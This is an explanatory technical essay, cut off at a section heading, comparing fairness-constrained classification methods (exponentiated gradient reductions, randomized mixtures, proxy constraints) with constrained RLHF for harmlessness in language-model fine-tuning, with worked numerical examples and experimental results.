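# What fairness-constrained learning reductions teach about harmlessness constraints in language model fine-tuning

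## Two problems of learning under a constraint

Most machine-learning systems learn by minimizing or maximizing one number, such as the share of wrong predictions. Constrained learning adds a second number and a limit on it. Two bodies of research have arrived at nearly the same mathematics for this task. Researchers in fair classification train a classifier (a rule that sorts cases into categories such as "approve" and "deny") to make few errors while treating different groups similarly. Researchers who fine-tune language models, the systems behind chatbots, train them to be helpful while keeping the harmfulness of their responses low. The fairness research is a few years older and includes theorems and a good record of how the method fails.

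Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, set out the fairness problem for training examples with three parts: a person's features X, a protected attribute A such as race or sex, and a true label Y, for instance 1 for someone who repays a loan and 0 for someone who defaults. In simplified form, the task is to find a classifier h that solves

minimize err(h) subject to gap(h) ≤ c,

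where err(h) is the share of wrong predictions, gap(h) is a difference between groups and c is the largest difference allowed. For language models, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, wrote

maximize J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ 0.

Here π is the policy, the language model treated as a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. J_R(π) is the average helpfulness score of its responses, and J_C(π) is their average harmfulness score, or cost, plus a constant that the developer sets to tighten or loosen the limit. In both problems, the constraint violation is the amount by which a trained model exceeds its limit.

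### Two measures of fairness

The choice of what counts as a difference between groups matters a great deal. Suppose a lender's classifier produces these results for two groups of 100 applicants.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 60 | 20 |
| Would repay and get approval | 45 (75%) | 15 (75%) |
| Would default | 40 | 80 |
| Would default and get approval | 10 (25%) | 20 (25%) |
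| All approvals | 55 (55%) | 35 (35%) |

Demographic parity requires the same approval rate in every group. This classifier violates it by approving 55% of one group and 35% of the other. It also fails the looser "four-fifths rule" of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which requires each group's selection rate to be at least 80% of the highest group's, because 35% is only 64% of 55%. Agarwal and colleagues compare each group's rate with the overall rate, here 45%, which gives a gap of 10 percentage points. If the limit were 5 points, the classifier would violate the constraint by 5 points.

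Equalized odds compares only people with the same true label. It requires groups to have equal true positive rates (the share approved among those who would repay) and equal false positive rates (the share approved among those who would default). The classifier in the table meets both requirements, with a true positive rate of 75% and a false positive rate of 25% in each group.

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed equalized odds to remedy two flaws in demographic parity, both of which the table shows. First, the lender could reach parity by approving 55 people from group B at random. On average, this would approve 11 of the 20 who would repay and 44 of the 80 who would default, which would serve group B poorly and cost the lender money. Second, a perfect predictor, which approves exactly the 60 and the 20 who would repay, satisfies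 equalized odds but badly violates demographic parity.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Nobody can count helpfulness the way a lender counts defaults, so reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) learns a score from human choices. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps: train a language model that can follow instructions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimize the language model against the reward model. RLHF once dominated the fine-tuning of chatbots, but it is now one of several stages, alongside imitation of good answers and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

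The preferences usually come in pairs. A person sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of such choices, gives each response y to a prompt x a score r(x, y) and assumes that

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance of being preferred, and a lead of 3 gives it 95%. The reward model is typically a language model with a small extra layer that outputs the score. Developers train it by minimizing −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)), averaged over the comparisons, which pushes the chosen response's score above the rejected one's.

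Only differences between scores enter the formula, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing. This doesn't matter for a reward, but a limit such as "average cost at most zero" is meaningless unless the zero point is defined. Dai and colleagues therefore collect a separate label, harmful or harmless, for each response, and train their cost model to score harmful responses above zero and harmless ones below.

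In the last step the policy generates responses to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Left alone, this process tends to run off course, so developers add a charge for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it stood before this step:

maximize E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. One can estimate it by sampling responses from the policy and averaging log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x). The divergence is zero when the two models give identical probabilities and grows as the policy favors responses that the reference model would rarely produce. A larger β keeps the policy closer to its starting point. Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations use this KL penalty as of 2026.

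The penalty is there because the reward model only approximates what people want. With enough optimization, the score keeps rising while the quality of the responses peaks and then declines, an effect known as over-optimization. A 2022 experiment by Bai and colleagues, which Lambert reproduces, showed this effect by splitting a set of preference data in half, fitting a reward model to each half and training a policy against one of the two. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on that reward model stopped carrying over to the other. The KL penalty slows this drift, but it penalizes a harmful change as much as an equally large harmless one. Constrained RLHF therefore adds the limit on expected cost.

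### The Lagrangian as a game

The usual way to handle a limit is to turn it into a penalty. For the fairness problem the combined objective, called the Lagrangian, is

L(h, λ) = err(h) + λ · (gap(h) − c), with λ ≥ 0.

The weight λ is the Lagrange multiplier. If there are several limits, each has its own multiplier. If λ is too small, the penalty is too weak to keep the classifier within the limit, and if it is too large, the classifier loses more accuracy than the limit requires. Since nobody knows the right value in advance, the method adjusts λ during training.

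Agarwal and colleagues treat this as a game between two players. The learner, a training algorithm, chooses the classifier to minimize L, and the multiplier player chooses λ to maximize it. The multiplier player is a rule that raises λ while the classifier exceeds the limit and lowers λ, but never below zero, while the classifier is under the limit. If the learner picks a classifier that breaks the limit, the multiplier player can raise L without bound, so the learner's best strategy is to find the most accurate classifier within the limit, which is the original problem. Agarwal and colleagues solve it by a reduction, meaning that they repeatedly call an ordinary classification algorithm. Dai and colleagues use the same construction for language models: the learner minimizes −J_R(π) + λ · J_C(π) over policies while the multiplier player maximizes it over λ. Unlike the KL penalty's coefficient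 β, which normally stays where the developer set it, λ changes with the measured cost.

A solution of the game is a saddle point, a pair of choices from which neither player can gain by changing only its own choice. At this point, L is at a minimum along the learner's direction and a maximum along the multiplier player's direction, like the middle of a horse's saddle, which gives the point its name.

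Saddle points of this kind are sure to exist when the problem is convex and both players choose from closed, bounded sets. Convexity means, roughly, that any two candidate models can be blended into a third whose error and gap are no worse than the average of theirs. Without convexity, there may be no saddle point. Suppose the learner has only two classifiers and the limit on the gap is 10 points. The accurate classifier has an error of 10% and a gap of 20 points, while the equal-rate classifier has an error of 30% and no gap. Their values of L are 0.10 + 0.1λ and 0.30 − 0.1λ, which are equal at λ = 1. Below that value, the learner picks the accurate classifier, whose gap exceeds the limit, so λ rises. Above it, the learner picks the equal-rate classifier, whose gap is below the limit, so λ falls and the cycle repeats.

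The learner can resolve this by randomizing between classifiers. If the lender tosses a fair coin for each applicant to decide which classifier to use, the expected error is 20% and the gap is exactly 10 points. At λ = 1, neither player can then do better. This randomized classifier, or mixture, also has a lower error than the best single classifier within the limit, whose error is 30%. The effect does not depend on having so few classifiers. *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation* (2024) gives an example where the only deterministic classifiers that satisfy demographic parity approve everyone or no one and are wrong half the time, while a randomized one has an error of 3/8. In *Two-Player Games for Efficient Non-Convex Constrained Optimization*, Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan (2018) give a counterexample with continuous parameters, in which the learner's best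 reply to any λ is a corner of a rectangle and all four corners violate the constraints. They conclude that we should not expect the common practice of treating a non-convex problem as if it were convex to converge reliably to a single solution.

This also concerns language models, because neural networks are non-convex. However, a language model already samples its responses at random, and its expected reward and cost are linear in the response probabilities, just as a mixture's error and group rates are linear in its weights. If training could set those probabilities freely, the game would be convex. Training instead adjusts the network's parameters, and the game is not convex in them.

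### How the parts correspond

| | Fair classification | Constrained RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Learner's choice | Classifier h | Policy π |
| Data | Labelled examples with group membership | Prompts, with responses sampled from the policy |
| Objective | Low classification error | High expected reward |
| Limited quantity | Gap between group rates | Expected cost |
| Source of the measurement | Counts of predictions and labels | A cost model trained on human judgments |
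| Adjustable weight | λ for each group limit | λ for the cost limit |
| Fixed weight | None in the basic problem | β on the KL penalty |

The two problems differ most in the row on measurement. Anyone with the predictions and group labels can recompute a group gap by counting, though equalized odds also requires the true labels. Expected cost comes from another neural network, which may be wrong.

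Fairness researchers have documented three failures of constrained training that could have counterparts in language models. One is poor constraint generalization, where a constraint that holds on the training data may not hold on new data. In *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints*, Cotter, Gupta and colleagues (2018) ask whether a classifier that reaches 80% parity in training will still reach it afterwards, and answer "not quite". A model can overfit a constraint just as it can overfit its labels, so it will probably violate the constraint slightly on new examples. For a language model, the new examples are prompts that were not in its training data.

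Dependence on randomized classifiers is a more practical problem. The guarantee applies to the mixture, and individual classifiers in it may break the limit, as the accurate classifier did above. But a randomized classifier can give different answers to two applicants with identical files, which a lender will not want. Cotter, Gupta and Narasimhan's *On Making Stochastic Classifiers Deterministic* (2019) notes that this randomness can make such classifiers hard to use, and studies how closely a deterministic classifier can approximate them. The problem remains in *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026), which obtains a deterministic classifier by fixing λ at its learned value and training again, at the risk of lower accuracy or a mild violation. A developer who wants to release one language model faces a similar choice.

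The remaining failure comes from proxy constraints, which replace the intended quantity with one that is easier to optimize. An approval rate changes in jumps as individual applicants cross the cut-off, so it gives the usual training algorithms no slope to follow. Researchers therefore replace the yes-or-no decision with a smooth function of the classifier's score. Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg (2020) show in *Too Relaxed to Be Fair* that a classifier can be perfectly fair by the smooth measure and highly unfair by the true one. Adding the same constant to every applicant's score leaves the popular linear version of the measure unchanged, although it can turn denials into approvals for far more people in one group than in the other. Constrained RLHF has no exact count to check against because the cost model is itself a proxy, so a policy can satisfy the limit on the cost model's scores while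 people would still judge many of its responses harmful.

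## Exponentiated gradient on four fairness data sets (2018)

Agarwal and colleagues measure group gaps by counting yes-or-no decisions, without a smooth approximation. They can do this because their method doesn't use the slope of the gap. It turns the gap into a penalty on each training example, then uses these penalties in an ordinary classification algorithm, such as a linear model, a decision tree learner or a neural network. Exponentiated gradient is the rule that adjusts the penalties from one round to the next.

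### Fairness as linear inequalities

The method accepts any definition of fairness that fits the form

M μ(h) ≤ c.

Here μ(h) is a list of conditional averages, such as the approval rate in each group. The matrix M selects the averages to compare, and c lists the largest differences allowed. Each average has the form

μ_j(h) = E[g_j(X, A, Y, h(X)) | E_j],

which is the mean of some quantity g_j, between 0 and 1, among the people to whom the event E_j applies.

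For demographic parity, g_j is the decision itself, 1 for approval and 0 for denial. There is one event for each group ("belongs to group a") and one that covers everybody. The requirement that group a's approval rate μ_a equal the overall rate μ_* then becomes two inequalities:

μ_a(h) − μ_*(h) ≤ 0 and μ_*(h) − μ_a(h) ≤ 0.

Replacing the zeros with 0.05 allows each group's rate to differ from the overall rate by up to 5 percentage points. The *Mitigation* page in the documentation of Fairlearn, an open-source library that implements the method, gives the example of a classifier that selects 60% of group a and 20% of group b, with an overall rate of 40%. Each group is 20 points from the overall rate, but the two groups are 40 points apart. In general, a limit on the distance from the overall rate allows up to twice that distance between two groups, so a lender who wants all groups within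 5 points of each other should set the limit at 2.5 points.

Equalized odds works the same way, except that each event combines a group with a true label, such as "belongs to group a and would repay". Two groups and two labels give four events and therefore eight inequalities.

In this form, the event E_j must not depend on the classifier. This excludes calibration, which requires that people with the same predicted risk default equally often in every group, and predictive parity, which requires that approved applicants be equally likely to repay in every group. In both cases, the classifier determines who is included in the average.

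The restriction matters because the method mixes classifiers and requires a mixture's rates to equal the weighted averages of its members' rates. Approval rates have this property, but repayment rates among approved applicants do not. Suppose one classifier approves 10 people, of whom 9 repay, and another approves 90, of whom 45 repay. Their repayment rates are 90% and 50%, which average to 70%. But a lender who uses each classifier half the time approves 50 people on average, of whom 27 repay, a rate of 54%.

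### From multipliers to example weights

Each group has two multipliers under demographic parity, one that penalizes an approval rate above the overall rate and one that penalizes a rate below it. Let λ_a be the "too high" multiplier minus the "too low" multiplier, so that λ_a can be negative. Apart from a term that does not depend on the classifier, the Lagrangian is

err(h) + Σ_a λ_a · (μ_a(h) − μ_*(h)).

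Group a's approval rate is the number of approvals in the group divided by the size of the group. If the group makes up a share p_a of the n training examples, this rate equals the average, over all n examples, of h(X_i)/p_a for members of the group and 0 for everyone else. Substituting this into the Lagrangian gives

(1/n) Σ_i [ 1{h(X_i) ≠ Y_i} + h(X_i) · (λ_{A_i}/p_{A_i} − Σ_a λ_a) ],

where 1{...} equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. The fairness penalty, which concerned whole groups, is now a sum over individual examples. Each term depends only on the prediction for that example, so every example has its own price for each possible prediction:

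- Predicting 0 costs 1 if the true label is 1, and nothing otherwise.
- Predicting 1 costs 1 if the true label is 0, and nothing otherwise, plus the adjustment λ_{A_i}/p_{A_i} − Σ_a λ_a.

Finding the classifier with the lowest total cost is a well-studied problem called cost-sensitive classification, with good algorithms for many types of classifier.

Suppose groups A and B each make up half of the data, λ_A is 0.2 and λ_B is 0. The adjustment is 0.2/0.5 − 0.2 = 0.2 for group A and 0/0.5 − 0.2 = −0.2 for group B, so the cost of an approval rises by 0.2 in group A and falls by 0.2 in group B. Most classification software accepts a label and a weight for each example instead of two costs. The label is the prediction with the lower cost, and the weight is the difference between the two costs.

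| Applicant | Cost of denial | Cost of approval | Training label | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, repaid | 1 | 0.2 | Approve | 0.8 |
| Group A, defaulted | 0 | 1.2 | Deny | 1.2 |
| Group B, repaid | 1 | −0.2 | Approve | 1.2 |
| Group B, defaulted | 0 | 0.8 | Deny | 0.8 |

In group A, a wrongful denial now counts for less than a wrongful approval, and in group B the reverse is true. The classification algorithm will tend to approve fewer people in group A and more in group B, although it has no fairness constraint of its own. Group membership affects only the weights, so the final classifier can work without the protected attribute, as long as the attribute was available during training.

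An adjustment larger than 1 changes labels as well as weights. With λ_A at 1.5 and λ_B at 0, the cost of approving someone in group A rises by 1.5. Denying an applicant who repaid has a cost of 1, which is now lower than the cost of approval, so the example enters training with the label "deny" and a weight of 0.5. Because the formula divides by p_a, a smaller multiplier is enough to change labels in a small group. If group A made up only 5% of the data, a multiplier of 0.2 would raise the cost of approval there by 0.2/0.05 − 0.2 = 3.8, and every repayer in the group would get the label "deny".

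For equalized odds, the same derivation gives a separate adjustment for each combination of group and true label.

### The training loop

The method keeps a running score θ_k for each inequality, starting at zero. The user chooses a bound B on the sum of the multipliers, a learning rate η and a tolerance ν. Each round has five steps:

1. Turn the scores into multipliers, λ_k = B · exp(θ_k) / (1 + Σ_j exp(θ_j)).
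2. Compute the example weights and call the classification algorithm once to get a new classifier h_t. This algorithm is the oracle, which the theory assumes to find the best classifier for the given weights.
3. Form the mixture Q̂, which gives equal weight to every classifier trained so far, and the average λ̂ of all multipliers used so far.
4. Stop if neither player could gain more than ν by departing from the pair (Q̂, λ̂).
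5. Otherwise, add η times (measured gap − limit) to each score and start the next round.

The exponential in the first step makes the multipliers for repeatedly violated limits grow quickly relative to the others, and the denominator keeps the sum of all the multipliers below B.

The lender example from the previous section has two equal groups, four inequalities and a limit of 5 points. Suppose that B is 10 and η is 0.2. In the first round, all four scores are zero and every multiplier is 10/5 = 2. The "too high" and "too low" multipliers cancel, so the oracle trains an ordinary classifier. Suppose that it approves 55% of group A, 35% of group B and 45% overall. Group A's rate is 0.10 above the overall rate, which exceeds the limit by 0.05, so the score for "group A too high" rises to 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01. The score for "group B too low" also rises to 0.01. The other two scores fall to 0.2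 × (−0.10 − 0.05) = −0.03. The new multipliers are about 2.04 for the two violated inequalities and 1.96 for the others, so λ_A is 0.08 and λ_B is −0.08. In the second round, the penalty for an approval is 0.16 higher in group A and 0.16 lower in group B.

The stopping test needs each player's best alternative. Finding the learner's takes one more oracle call, with the multipliers set to λ̂. The multiplier player's best alternative is to set all multipliers to zero if the mixture meets every limit, and otherwise to put all of B on the limit that the mixture violates most.

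Agarwal and colleagues use a 1996 result by Freund and Schapire to show that the averages approach a saddle point. The exponential rule is no-regret, meaning that over many rounds its average payoff comes close to that of the best fixed λ in hindsight. In each round, the learner's classifier also does at least as well against that round's λ as the mixture would have. Together, these imply that no fixed λ does much better than λ̂ against the mixture. A similar argument shows that no classifier does much better than the mixture against λ̂.

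### Why the answer is a mixture

The saddle point result applies to the averages, and the individual classifiers need not converge. Suppose the limit on the gap is 0.05 and the learner is choosing between two classifiers, one with 10% error and a gap of 0.10, the other with 14% error and no gap. As in the earlier example with two classifiers, the learner keeps switching between them, here whenever λ crosses 0.4.

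If the two classifiers appear equally often, the mixture has an error of (10% + 14%)/2 = 12% and a gap of (0.10 + 0)/2 = 0.05. It meets the limit exactly, with an error 2 percentage points lower than that of the only single classifier that does. A developer who kept only the last classifier from training could end up with the one whose gap is 0.10, twice the limit.

The averaging also offsets gaps in opposite directions. An equal mixture of a classifier that favors group A by 0.10 and one that favors group B by 0.10 has no gap, even though every decision comes from a classifier that favors one of the groups.

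### The guarantees and their assumptions

Agarwal and colleagues prove that after T rounds, the most that either player could gain by deviating is at most

B · log(K + 1)/(ηT) + ηρ²B,

where K is the number of inequalities and ρ is the largest amount by which any classifier in the family can violate one of them. With the learning rate η = ν/(2ρ²B), the loop stops after at most 4ρ²B² · log(K + 1)/ν² rounds. The number of constraints hardly matters, since it appears only in the logarithm, but B and ν matter a lot. For demographic parity with two groups, B = 10 and ν = 0.01, the bound is about 26 million rounds. Fairlearn stops after 50 by default. It also adds a step that the original algorithm lacks: after each round, it solves for the best mixture of the classifiers found so far instead of relying on the equal-weight average.

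The other guarantees compare the final mixture Q̂ with Q*, the most accurate mixture that satisfies the limits on the true population. For most common families of classifiers, with high probability,

err(Q̂) ≤ err(Q*) + 2ν + Õ(1/√n),

and for demographic parity with a limit of c, every group a satisfies

|approval rate in a − overall approval rate| ≤ c + (1 + 2ν)/B + Õ(1/√n_a).

Here n is the number of training examples, n_a is the number in group a, and Õ leaves out constants and logarithmic factors.

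The last term makes the guarantee weakest for small groups. It covers the difference between a rate in the training data and the same rate in the population, and it shrinks only as the group grows. Part of it reflects how flexible the classifier family is. The rest, for a single rate, is 2/√n_a + √(ln(2/δ)/(2n_a)), where δ is the accepted probability that the bound fails. If δ is 5%, this is 3.4 percentage points for a group of 10,000 and 34 points for a group of 100. The term then counts twice, because the theory also relaxes the limit during training by the same amount so that sampling error doesn't rule out Q*. Equalized odds weakens the guarantee further because it splits each group by true label. If a group has 1,000 members and 10% of them would repay, its true positive rate rests on 100 people. These are worst-case bounds, and the actual violation may be much smaller, but a developer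 who relies on the theorem alone can guarantee very little to a small minority.

The term (1 + 2ν)/B arises because the multipliers are bounded. If a limit is violated by v, the multiplier player can put all of B on it, which adds a penalty of B · v. At an approximate saddle point, B · v can be at most 1 + 2ν, because the error rate can't change by more than 1. With ν = 0.01, a bound of B = 10 allows an excess of about 10 percentage points, which is useless in practice. Raising B to 100 reduces the allowed excess to about 1 point but multiplies the bound on the number of rounds by 100.

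This reasoning also requires that some classifier meets the limits. This is trivially true for demographic parity and equalized odds, because a classifier that denies everyone has no gap of either kind. A language model that refuses every request would presumably meet a limit on harmfulness similarly.

The assumption of an exact oracle is harder to satisfy. Logistic regression, for example, minimizes a smooth loss instead of the weighted number of errors, so the classifier it finds may not be the best one for the given weights. *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (Boubekraoui, d'Aloisio and Di Marco, 2026) shows that if the oracle's answer is always within τ of the best, the distance from a saddle point is at most τ plus a term that shrinks as 1/√T. More rounds reduce only the second term. In the guarantees above, τ adds to ν, so the error bound grows by 2τ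 and the violation bound by 2τ/B. Raising B is likely to raise τ as well, because τ is measured on the Lagrangian, where the penalties can be as large as B times a violation. The division by B therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a poor oracle harms fairness less than accuracy.

The guarantees hold for new people drawn at random from the same population as the training examples. They don't cover a lender whose applicants change after the classifier goes into use. Even without such a change, the bound allows some violations on new data, which later researchers tried to reduce by checking the constraints on separate examples.

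### The experiment

Agarwal and colleagues tested the method on four data sets, randomly splitting each into 75% for training and 25% for testing.

| Data set | Examples | Prediction | Protected attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 48,842 | Income above $50,000 a year | Gender, or gender combined with race |
| COMPAS | 7,918 | Whether a defendant reoffends | Race (black or white) |
| Law school | 20,649 | Whether a student eventually passes the bar exam | Race (black or white) |
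| Dutch census | 60,420 | Whether a person has a prestigious occupation | Gender |

Adult and COMPAS appear throughout the fairness literature. Adult contains demographic and employment information about people in the United States. In the version that Boubekraoui and colleagues use, 24% of people are in the higher of two income groups, so a classifier that predicts the lower group for everyone is wrong only 24% of the time and satisfies demographic parity. The COMPAS data set comes from the news organization ProPublica and is named after a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. It contains defendants' criminal histories, time spent in jail and prison, demographics and COMPAS scores. In Boubekraoui and colleagues' version, 46% reoffended, so always predicting the more common outcome would be wrong 46% of the time.

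For the oracle, Agarwal and colleagues used logistic regression and gradient-boosted decision trees, which combine many small trees. They trained with limits from 0.001 to 0.1 and then measured the error and the largest group gap on the test data. There were three baselines:

- Post-processing, by Hardt and colleagues, takes a finished classifier and adjusts its decisions separately for each group. It needs to know each person's group at prediction time.
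- Reweighting, by Kamiran and Calders (2012), gives the training examples fixed weights that remove the statistical link between group and label.
- Relabeling, by the same authors, changes the labels of training examples near an initial classifier's cut-off until the groups have equal rates, then trains again.

Reweighting and relabeling apply only to demographic parity, and relabeling works only with two groups. To keep the comparison fair, all methods could use the protected attribute as a feature.

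The reduction matched or beat every baseline, up to statistical uncertainty. Post-processing made the gap indistinguishable from zero, but sometimes had a higher error than the reduction did at a similar gap. Reweighting gave good accuracy for the gap it reached, but that gap was often substantial, as one would expect when the weights are fixed in advance and are not adjusted if the trained classifier still has a gap. Relabeling often had both a higher error and a larger gap than other methods.

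In these tests, nearly all methods removed much or all of the fairness gap with little loss of accuracy, except on the Dutch census data, where the error grew the most in relative terms.

These results are better than the theorems alone would suggest. The COMPAS training set has about 5,900 examples. Even if they divided evenly among the four combinations of race and outcome, the statistical term for a single rate would be almost 9 percentage points, before any allowance for the flexibility of the classifiers. Most of the limits in the experiment were far tighter. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the method works on data like these, but not that the violation will be small for a group with few members, because all four data sets are large and most comparisons involve only two groups. The random split also guarantees that the test examples come from the same population as the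 training examples.

### Grid search for a single classifier

Agarwal and colleagues offer a simpler variant for users who need one deterministic classifier. The user trains a classifier for each of many values of λ and picks the one with the best combination of error and gap.

Grid search takes little computation with two groups. The adjustments to the cost of approval, δ_A and δ_B, always satisfy p_A · δ_A + p_B · δ_B = 0, so choosing one determines the other. Demographic parity therefore requires a search over one number, and equalized odds over two, one for each true label. With four groups, demographic parity requires a search over three numbers and equalized odds over six. Trying 20 values for each number would require training 8,000 and 64 million classifiers, respectively. Agarwal and colleagues considered both searches too much computation and did not run grid search on the four-group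 version of Adult.

On the training data, grid search sometimes failed to reach the smallest gaps that the mixture reached. The example with two classifiers shows one way this can happen. Only a mixture has 12% error and a gap of 0.05, and no value of λ makes the learner return it, so under a limit of 0.05 grid search has to return the classifier with 14% error. On the test data, grid search's results were very close to those of the full method, so in these cases the mixture's advantage in training mostly disappeared on new examples. Later work converts a finished mixture into one classifier without using a grid.

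### The method in 2025–2026

The reduction is still in regular use. Fairlearn and AIF360, IBM's fairness toolkit, both offer it with the same default settings. According to Fairlearn's *Frequently asked questions*, the library grew out of a Microsoft Research project and had its latest release in June 2026. AIF360 had its latest release in April 2024.

A trained model in Fairlearn consists of a list of classifiers and a list of weights. For each person, the software draws one classifier according to the weights and applies it. Users can fix the random seed to make the predictions repeatable.

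The method is also still a common baseline, partly out of habit. Defrance, Bied and colleagues (2025) observe in *BiMi Sheets* that researchers usually compare new fairness methods with a small set of older ones, mostly from 2016 to 2019, and ignore more recent work. They also searched the toolkits' documentation and could not find a clear statement of which kinds of protected attribute the reductions in either toolkit can handle. Fairlearn now states that all of its mitigation methods support attributes with more than two values.

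Boubekraoui and colleagues reran the original method on Adult, COMPAS and a German credit data set, again with logistic regression. It did best on whichever definition of fairness it was trained for. On Adult, though, training for demographic parity made the classifier less fair than the unconstrained one on both measures that use true labels. The method allows this because a multiplier responds only to the gap written into the constraints. Training for both definitions at once reduced the gaps on every measure and data set, although training for just one sometimes reduced a particular gap further.

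Their paper mainly extends the method to more than two classes. Each class gets its own set of inequalities, so demographic parity with two groups and three classes requires 12. Each training example gets a weight for every class, and the class with the highest positive weight becomes its label for that round. In about 90% of comparisons on seven data sets with three or more classes, at least one version of the extended method was fairer than plain logistic regression and no less accurate. Accuracy fell slightly on the two data sets with the most classes. With gradient-boosted trees as the oracle, the extended method gave better trade-offs than a rival that modifies the training data, but with random forests the rival did better. Boubekraoui and colleagues suggest that random forests respond less smoothly to changes in the weights, so the multiplier updates act partly as noise.

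*Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* moves further from the original design, toward the way developers train language models. In each round, it takes a few gradient steps on a neural network instead of calling an oracle that trains a classifier to completion. The loss is standard cross-entropy with weights that depend on λ. The guarantee includes a term for how far, on average, these partly trained networks fall short of the best reply. The small-group problem also remains and is slightly worse, because the statistical part of the violation bound adds up a term for every group, so one small group weakens the guarantee for all of them.

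Another extension changes the type of limit. Agarwal, Dudík and Wu (2019), in *Fair Regression*, apply the reduction to numerical predictions, such as a student's future grades. One of their constraints, bounded group loss, requires the average prediction error in each group to stay below a fixed level:

E[loss(Y, f(X)) | A = a] ≤ ζ for every group a.

Bounded group loss is closer to constrained RLHF than a limit on the gap between groups is, because it caps an average, as a limit on expected harmfulness does. It can also be infeasible, since there may be no predictor whose error is below ζ in every group, whereas denying everyone always satisfies demographic parity. Agarwal, Dudík and Wu treat infeasibility as useful information, because it means that the developer needs more data or better features for the affected group. Bounded group loss is also the only constraint that Fairlearn's reductions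 support for problems with more than two classes.

The method's biggest practical drawback is the amount of training it requires. The Alan Turing Institute's *Exponentiated Gradient Reduction* page warns that convergence can be slow and sensitive to the learning rate and tolerance, and that repeated retraining takes a lot of computation for large data sets or complex models. An ordinary computer can easily run fifty rounds of logistic regression on Adult, but fifty complete fine-tuning runs of a large language model would be very expensive, and the developer would then have to store up to fifty models and draw one at random for each response.

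## Proxy constraints and mixtures of classifiers on the Adult data (2018–2019)

In *Two-Player Games for Efficient Non-Convex Constrained Optimization*, Cotter and colleagues greatly reduce the computation and storage that mixtures require. They train one model with ordinary gradient steps, save copies of it along the way, and build a mixture from a handful of those copies. A group's approval rate has no usable gradient, so the method also uses proxy constraints for the gradient steps.

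### A game that no single model can settle

In the counterexample from the first section, the models that meet every limit lie in a triangle inside a rectangle. The learner always returns a corner of the rectangle, and all four corners break the limits. This happens because the learner minimizes a strictly concave objective, whose graph is shaped like a dome. The limits are linear, so adding them as penalties tilts the dome but does not flatten it, and its lowest point over the rectangle is still at a corner.

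A version with one parameter shows the arithmetic. Let θ lie between −1 and 1, and minimize −θ² subject to θ ≤ 0.5 and θ ≥ −0.5. The Lagrangian is

−θ² + λ₁(θ − 0.5) + λ₂(−θ − 0.5).

For any λ₁ and λ₂, its minimum is at −1 or 1. If λ₁ is larger, the learner picks −1, which breaks the second limit, so λ₂ rises until the learner switches to 1, which breaks the first. The best values within the limits, 0.5 and −0.5, are never a best reply. An equal mixture of −1 and 1 solves the game. Its average θ is 0, which meets both limits, although each model in the mixture breaks one. Its objective is −1, compared with −0.25 for the best single model within the limits.

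For such mixtures, Cotter and colleagues prove a guarantee like that of Agarwal and colleagues, with a better bound on the violation when some model meets every limit with room to spare. If it does so by a margin γ, then

expected violation ≤ ε / (R − Λ), where Λ ≤ (ε + range) / γ.

Here ε is the total that the two players could gain by deviating, R is the bound on the sum of the multipliers (called B in the previous section), Λ is the sum of the average multipliers, and the range is the difference between the highest and lowest values of the objective. Suppose the limit on a group gap is 5 percentage points. A classifier that denies everyone has no gap, so it meets the limit with a margin of 0.05. With ε = 0.02 and an error rate between 0 and 1, Λ is at most 1.02/0.05 = 20.4. If R is 40, the expected violation on the training data is at most 0.02/19.6, or about 0.1 percentage points. The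 corresponding term in the earlier guarantee, (1 + 2ν)/B, is about 2.6 points at the same settings. The improvement depends on some classifier meeting the limit with a margin, which is impossible if the limit is a gap of exactly zero.

### Shrinking the mixture

After training, the developer has T saved classifiers and can measure the error and the violations of each. Finding the best mixture of them is then a linear program, a type of problem that standard software solves quickly:

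minimize Σ p_t · err(h_t) subject to Σ p_t · g_i(h_t) ≤ ε for every limit i.

The weights p_t are nonnegative and sum to 1, and g_i(h_t) is the amount by which classifier h_t exceeds limit i. In practice, Cotter and colleagues search for the smallest ε that allows a solution.

With m limits, this program has a best solution that uses at most m + 1 classifiers. A linear program always has a best solution at a corner of its feasible region, and with T unknown weights, at least T of the conditions hold exactly at a corner. One is that the weights add up to 1, and at most m are limits. At least T − m − 1 must therefore have the form p_t = 0, so at most m + 1 weights are above zero. Only limits that the mixture meets exactly count toward this bound.

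Suppose that training has produced four classifiers that all favor the same group, and that the limit on the gap is 10 points.

| Classifier | Error | Gap | Equal mixture | Best mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 20 points | 1/4 | 0 |
| 2 | 12% | 14 points | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 16% | 8 points | 1/4 | 2/3 |
| 4 | 30% | 0 points | 1/4 | 0 |

The equal mixture has an error of 17% and a gap of 10.5 points, so it narrowly exceeds the limit. The best mixture has an error of 14.7% and a gap of exactly 10 points, and it needs only two classifiers. The best single classifier within the limit has an error of 16%.

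Sometimes one model is enough. Cotter and colleagues trained a small neural network to classify handwritten digits from four data sets, each corrupted in a different way, and tried to minimize the highest of the four error rates. They saved 100 versions during training. The linear program put all the weight on one of them, which had test errors of 1.62% to 1.67% on the four sets. An equal mixture of all 100 had errors of 1.96% to 2.15%. Part of the benefit of shrinking probably comes from discarding early versions, when the network was still inaccurate.

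### The proxy-Lagrangian

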